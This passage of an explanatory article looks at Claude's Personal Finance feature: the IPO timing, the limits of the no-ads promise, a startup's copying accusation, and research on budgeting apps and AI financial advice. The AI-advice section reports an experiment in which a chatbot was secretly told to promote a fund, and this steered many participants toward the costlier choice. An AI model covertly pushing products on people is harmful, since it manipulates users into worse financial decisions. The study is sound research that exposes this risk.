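Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, two weeks after launching Personal Finance. Its IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, passing the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50, above the offer price of $83, and fell to around $95 by mid-afternoon. A private sale of shares to investors including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia brought the total raised to $107.3 billion, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026).

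Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott told MediaPost that Claude had "a solid enterprise user base" but was "not competitive as a consumer AI platform." Launching a tool for ordinary households shortly before the share sale might have helped Anthropic suggest to investors that this could change.

But the evidence for a link is mostly the timing. Anthropic was already working on the feature in September, before it published its prospectus on October 26. The likely income from budgeting customers is also far too small to settle investors' disagreement over what Anthropic is worth. The opening price valued the company at more than $2 trillion, while the research firm New Constructs had said in October that it might be worth as little as $144 billion.

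After the listing, shareholders could press Anthropic to earn more from each subscriber, perhaps through familiar methods such as advertising and commissions. They could not easily force the change, because seven founders keep 50.1% of the votes, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. For now, the founders can keep the no-ads promise if they want to and vote together.

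### What the no-ads promise covers

Anthropic promises no ads or sponsored recommendations and has no financial products to sell, so it avoids a conflict of interest common in free budgeting apps.

Suppose a user has $5,000 to put in a savings account. Bank A pays 4% interest and gives the app nothing. Bank B pays 3.5% but gives the app $50 for each new customer. Choosing Bank B costs the user $25 in interest over a year and earns the app $50. An honest app may still recommend Bank A, but it gives up $50 whenever the user follows that advice.

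The conflict has caused trouble. In 2022 the FTC accused Credit Karma of telling people they were "pre-approved" for credit cards when almost a third of those who applied were turned down. An application can lower a person's credit score even if the card company rejects it. Credit Karma agreed to pay $3 million to settle the case.

Like Anthropic, the budgeting apps YNAB and Monarch avoid commissions by charging users directly, mainly through subscriptions. Their customers, like Claude's, pay a known price instead of a hidden one, which is a fair exchange for people who would otherwise have accepted a poor offer. Someone who ignores all offers may be better off with a free app.

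The promise still leaves several things open:

- **Unpaid recommendations.** Claude can name a card or a bank if nobody pays Anthropic for the mention. If it searches the web first, it may rely on "best credit card" articles whose publishers earn commissions, so paid influence could reach the answer indirectly.
- **Other companies' connectors.** The promise concerns Personal Finance. A company whose connector a user adds to Claude may have products to promote.
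- **Future partners.** A ban on sponsored recommendations should stop any financial firm that Anthropic works with from buying a place in Claude's answers, but Anthropic has not explained how such partners would pay or be paid.
- **Anthropic's own subscriptions.** A user who asks Claude which subscriptions to cancel is asking a product that may be on the list. At $240 a year, a little-used Claude plan deserves the same scrutiny as a gym membership.

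Anthropic could also change its mind about ads. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a "last resort" in 2024, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. Anthropic has made a firmer commitment, and it needs ads less because it relies much less on income from consumers. MediaPost, reporting on Anthropic's draft share filing, also says the company is not building an advertising network. A subscriber can reasonably rely on the promise today and check it again if the terms change.

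### Did Anthropic copy a startup?

About an hour after Anthropic announced Personal Finance, the crypto investor Anthony Pompliano accused its employees on X of asking engineers at his startup, Silvia, about its technology and future plans, in contacts going back to April. Silvia also lets people link accounts and ask about their finances. Pompliano said an Anthropic employee had told Silvia days before the launch that a competing product was coming.

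Pompliano's post included no messages or screenshots, according to EconoTimes' *Pompliano Says Anthropic Sought Sensitive Details From Silvia Engineers* (2026). The article, published three days after the post, includes no reply from Anthropic, which does not appear to have responded publicly since.

The basic idea behind Silvia was public knowledge. Budgeting apps have gathered people's accounts in one place since the 2000s, and Perplexity, Era and OpenAI had all connected AI assistants to bank data by mid-May. Anthropic could have copied the concept from any of them, and it had seen Era do it inside Claude.

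This history doesn't settle the complaint, because Pompliano's accusation is about how Anthropic got its information. A company can freely copy a public idea, but tricking a competitor's engineers into revealing unreleased plans, or using details they had shared in confidence, would be a different matter. Whether either happened depends on what the employees asked, what reason they gave and what Silvia's engineers told them. The messages, if they exist, would show most of that.

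The warning before the launch is weak evidence of copying. Anthropic had been developing the feature for at least seven weeks by then, and an employee who wanted to hide the project would have had little reason to mention it.

The two products also seem to serve different people. Silvia reports more than 20,000 users and over $60 billion in linked assets, an average of about $3 million per user, though a few very rich customers could account for much of the total. People with that much money usually want to know about their investments, so if Anthropic did learn how Silvia works, it left out the part Silvia's customers probably value most.

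## Do tools like this improve people's finances?

Nobody appears to have published data on whether Personal Finance helps its users save money or avoid fees. The feature is a month old, and changes in savings or debt usually take longer to show. There is also little evidence on AI money advice in general. About half of Americans say they use AI for money advice, but researchers know very little about whether they act on it, according to Taha Choukhmane, a finance professor quoted by MIT Sloan. The closest evidence comes from older apps that show a person's accounts in one place, and from experiments that gave people money guidance from an AI.

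### Apps that show every account together

In Iceland, the company Meniga lets people link their checking, savings and credit card accounts and view them together. People needed a web browser to do this until November 14, 2014, when Meniga released a phone app. They then began checking their accounts more often. *Mobile Apps and Financial Decision Making* (Carlin, Olafsson and Pagel, 2023) compares the bank fees people paid before and after the release.

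They concentrated on non-sufficient funds (NSF) fees. When a customer tries to make a debit card purchase that would take them past their overdraft limit, an Icelandic bank refuses the purchase and charges an NSF fee of about $8 or $9.

Non-sufficient funds (NSF) fees per person fell by 14.1% in the 12-month comparison, 26.8% over 18 months and 38.4% over 24 months. The average user saved less than $5 a year in the 12-month comparison. That average includes many people who had no such fees to avoid, since only 27.4% of the 13,411 users in the study had an NSF charge between late 2011 and early 2017, according to Rice Business' *Here's One Way Mobile Banking Apps Can Save You Money*. Users who had paid the most in NSF fees before the app came out benefited more.

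The main weakness is that everyone could get the app at the same time. Iceland's economy was growing, which could also have reduced the fees, and other causes are more likely to affect a longer comparison. Results for late fees and overdraft interest were mixed.

Levi and Benartzi (2020), in *Mind the App*, found a much larger effect in the United States. They studied 729 people who had used a free account-linking service on a computer for at least three months, then installed its phone app within two weeks of release. Their logins rose from about four a month to more than 16. Their spending on things like restaurants, clothing and entertainment fell by 11.6%, or about $430 a month, and stayed lower for the following year. Rent, phone and utility bills didn't change significantly, which is consistent with people cutting what they could easily control.

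The $430 is a poor guide to what a typical household would save. The users' income averaged $16,900 a month, and the spending they could easily cut averaged $3,700.

### Are people who link accounts different?

People often install a budgeting app because they have just decided to spend less. Suppose subscribers link their accounts to Claude in January, and by June each spends $150 less a month. If they would have cut $120 anyway, Claude accounts for only $30 of the drop, but a before-and-after comparison would show the full $150.

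Levi and Benartzi tried to address this by studying people who installed the app as soon as it came out. Hundreds of people are unlikely to have decided to economize in the same two weeks, so the release probably prompted most of them to install it. Another 6,873 people installed the app later and were more likely to have done so because they had decided to save. They cut this kind of spending by 7.6%. If deciding to save alone explained the results, the later group should arguably have cut more than the early one. But people who install a finance app as soon as it comes out are still unusual, and Levi and Benartzi limit their conclusion to people who choose to use one.

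A randomized trial avoids this problem by using a lottery to decide who is offered the tool. Both groups should then contain about the same share of people who were already planning to save. Researchers have to compare everyone who was offered the tool with everyone who wasn't, because the people who choose to use it may be the ones who were already planning to save. If one in five people offered the tool links an account and saves an extra $50 a month as a result, the average increase across everyone offered it is $10 a month. Dividing that $10 by one-fifth gives the $50 increase for those who linked an account.

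Anthropic's gradual release could serve as such a trial if the company chose at random who got the feature first. But Anthropic would need to know how both groups' finances changed, and it sees bank records only for people who have linked an account. Researchers could ask subscribers in both groups to share their records, or work with a bank that already has them.

### Why looking at a balance helps

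Someone who sees $12 in checking can move money before a payment fails, or decide not to buy something. In an older Federal Reserve survey, 62% of people who used mobile banking on a smartphone said they had checked their balance or available credit before a large purchase in the past year. Half of those said they had then decided against buying something. The login times in Levi and Benartzi's study are consistent with this behavior, because phone use peaked between 4 and 6 p.m. on weekdays, when many people shop. The study can't show whether people learned something new from the balance or were just reminded of it at a useful time.

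How an app presents financial information can also affect spending. In *Personal Financial Information Presentation and Consumer Spending*, Levi (2025) ran a randomized experiment in which users of an account-linking app saw their net worth converted into a monthly income for life. People spent less when the app presented that figure as money to spend and prominently compared it with what they had been spending. A Claude user might learn more from asking how their spending compares with their take-home pay than from asking for their total spending.

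People are less inclined to check their finances when they expect bad news, which economists call the ostrich effect. In Levi and Benartzi's study, people who spent a large share of their income increased their logins less than others did, even though they cut their spending more. The people with the most to gain from checking may therefore be the least willing to do it. Avoiding bad news is easy with Claude, because someone who has missed three card payments can ask about their grocery spending instead.

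### Reminders can help with one fee and cause another

A reminder reaches people who would rather not look. Medina (2021), in *Side Effects of Nudging*, tested reminders on a financial management platform in Brazil. All the participants had recently paid a late fee on a credit card. As Medina (2018) explained in *Selective Attention in Consumer Finance*, the trial randomly divided 26,069 users into four groups:

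- 5,987 people got early messages about setting money aside for the card bill, and alerts close to the due date.
- 4,038 got only the due-date alerts.
- 10,090 got no messages.
- 5,954 got other messages, to test whether any contact from the platform would have the same effect.

The trial covered two billing cycles in late 2015. Reminders reduced late fees on cards by 14% but raised overdraft fees on checking accounts by 9%. For example, suppose someone has $350 in checking and a $400 card bill. If a reminder prompts them to pay the bill on time, they avoid the late fee but overdraw their checking account by $50. Users with a history of overdrafts paid 5% more in total fees, while everyone else paid 15% less.

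Reminders can also target overdrafts directly. *Can reducing friction help people avoid overdraft fees?* describes a trial by the finance app Charlie and the Common Cents Lab with about 4,000 users. After an overdraft fee, some users got a message with a button linking to their bank's page for opting out of overdrafts. The messages saved about $23 per person, or 9% of their annual overdraft fees. The button probably helped because people could act as soon as they read the message.

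A tool may improve one measure of people's finances without solving a bigger problem. *Does Saving Cause Borrowing?* (Medina and Pagel, 2023) analyzed an experiment with text messages about saving, aimed at 3.1 million bank customers. The most responsive customers increased their savings by 5.1%, but their credit card debt didn't change, even though some of them might have saved more money by paying it down. *Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers* (Adams, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2024) reported that a British credit card experiment changed the payment arrangements people signed up for, but not the outcome that mattered most to policymakers. The number of people who link an account or make a budget would be similarly weak evidence that Claude improves their finances.

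### Do people make better choices with an AI's help?

In recent experiments, AI guidance has helped, harmed or made no difference, depending on the advice and the kind of decision.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. One fund charged 2 units on each purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. If the index stays flat, someone who invests 50 units has 43.68 left after fees in the first fund and 42.68 in the second, while someone who invests 100 has more left in the second. Each person had one right answer, whatever the index did, and earned more real money by choosing it.

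Some participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. The researchers secretly instructed it to promote a fund they had chosen at random. Other participants consulted a person who earned a commission for promoting one of the funds.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
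|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Person without financial training | 80% | 49% |

Without advice, 64% chose the better fund, so the chatbot could leave people much better or much worse off than deciding alone. Telling them that the bank had a financial interest in their choice did not make them noticeably more cautious, which makes Anthropic's ban on sponsored recommendations more valuable than a disclosure would be. The 34% is close to a worst case for Claude, because an honest mistake would not come with a deliberate sales pitch. Still, the experiment shows how easily people can accept a wrong answer about fees.

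People don't always follow AI advice fully. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 South Korean employees divide an imaginary pension among 11 products. They then showed each employee either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio, both produced by OpenAI models in 2024, and let them change their own. About 81% did, and nearly all of those moved toward the recommendation, but on average they went only about halfway.

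On a scale where the conservative portfolio is 0 and the aggressive one is 100, the two groups ended up about 37 points apart. The advice changed how much risk people took but had no detectable effect on their expected return for that risk. Adding a short explanation to the recommendation made no clear difference either.

Advice may matter less when the decision depends on personal values. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT or another person, but neither kind of conversation changed how much people gave.

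#### Liking the advice and choosing well

*Money talks* (2025), a study by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, tested whether a chatbot could help people choose a savings account. The 9,305 adults in the study read about an imaginary saver and picked one of four types of account. Among those who had an ordinary question-and-answer page, 49% chose correctly. The share was 12 percentage points lower among those who had only the chatbot, and adding the chatbot to the page made no significant difference.

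About a quarter of the chatbot-only group never opened it, so they saw no guidance. But even those who asked it at least one follow-up question chose correctly only 40% of the time. People who had seen the chatbot were still more likely to say they would use one for future financial decisions.

The trial's chatbot was much more limited than Claude. It gave fixed, AI-written answers and let people pick from only three follow-up questions. Ahmed, Almond and colleagues (2025), who ran the trial, acknowledge that a more flexible chatbot might have done better. They also point to an earlier FCA trial in which a simple automated tool significantly improved people's decisions about repaying debt.

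*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and Sanz-Cruzado, 2025) also found that users' satisfaction was misleading. Participants preferred an AI adviser with an outgoing personality even though it gave worse advice. High ratings for Personal Finance would therefore be weak evidence that it helps.

#### Who asks, and how

In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane and colleagues calculated that most people would build larger savings and hold more diversified stock funds if they followed the advice AI models gave them. But the advice depended partly on how people asked. Questions written by women or by people with less financial knowledge led to advice that would leave them with less wealth, according to Blumberg's *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (2026). A March 2026 draft of *AI Financial Advice* put the differences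 between groups at 4% to 5% of wealth at retirement. Linked accounts could narrow this gap by supplying facts that users forget to mention, but Claude still can't see goals they leave out.

### How much of this applies to Claude?

The research on account-viewing apps applies best to the hub's overview page. Like the American app, the hub shows balances and spending together and can't move money. The Icelandic app couldn't move money either, and it didn't send push notifications, according to *FinTech and Consumer Well-Being in the Information Age* (Carlin, Olafsson and Pagel, 2018), an earlier draft of the study. Someone who opens the hub more often than they used to check their bank might get a similar benefit. That benefit would come from seeing the accounts, and none of these studies shows that a chatbot adds to it.

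The results for reminders are harder to apply because Claude answers only when asked. A user who has forgotten a bill still has to think to ask about bills. A weekly calendar reminder to open the hub would partly make up for this.

Claude may have an advantage over the Brazilian reminders because it can look at the card and the checking account together. A user can ask, "If I pay my card bill today, will I overdraw before payday?" A good answer could prevent the trade-off Medina found, if the balance is current and Claude hasn't overlooked a bill.

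The AI experiments mostly tested one-off choices between financial products, so they are better evidence of how people respond to Claude's recommendations than of what happens when Claude adds up their grocery spending every week. A trial that measured fees, savings and debt over a year would be much more informative.

### Who misses out because of the price?

About a quarter of US consumers lived in households that had paid an overdraft or insufficient-funds fee, according to a 2023 CFPB report cited by Rice Business. People with lower incomes or less education were more likely to live in these households, and a paid plan is also hardest for them to justify.

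A $240-a-year Claude plan costs about ten times the $23 that Charlie's messages saved and roughly 50 times the average saving in NSF fees in Iceland. Someone who pays $35 for each overdraft would have to avoid seven a year to cover the subscription. But Personal Finance costs nothing extra for people who already pay for Claude to help with their work.

Larger spending cuts could easily cover the price. In Levi and Benartzi's study, users with below-median incomes cut back more, but the group was wealthy, with a median income of $12,800 a month. Plaid's figure on first-time users doesn't show that these tools reach poorer households either, because it doesn't include their incomes.

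For someone who mainly wants to avoid overdrafts, a low-balance alert from their bank is a better first step because it's free and arrives without the customer having to ask.
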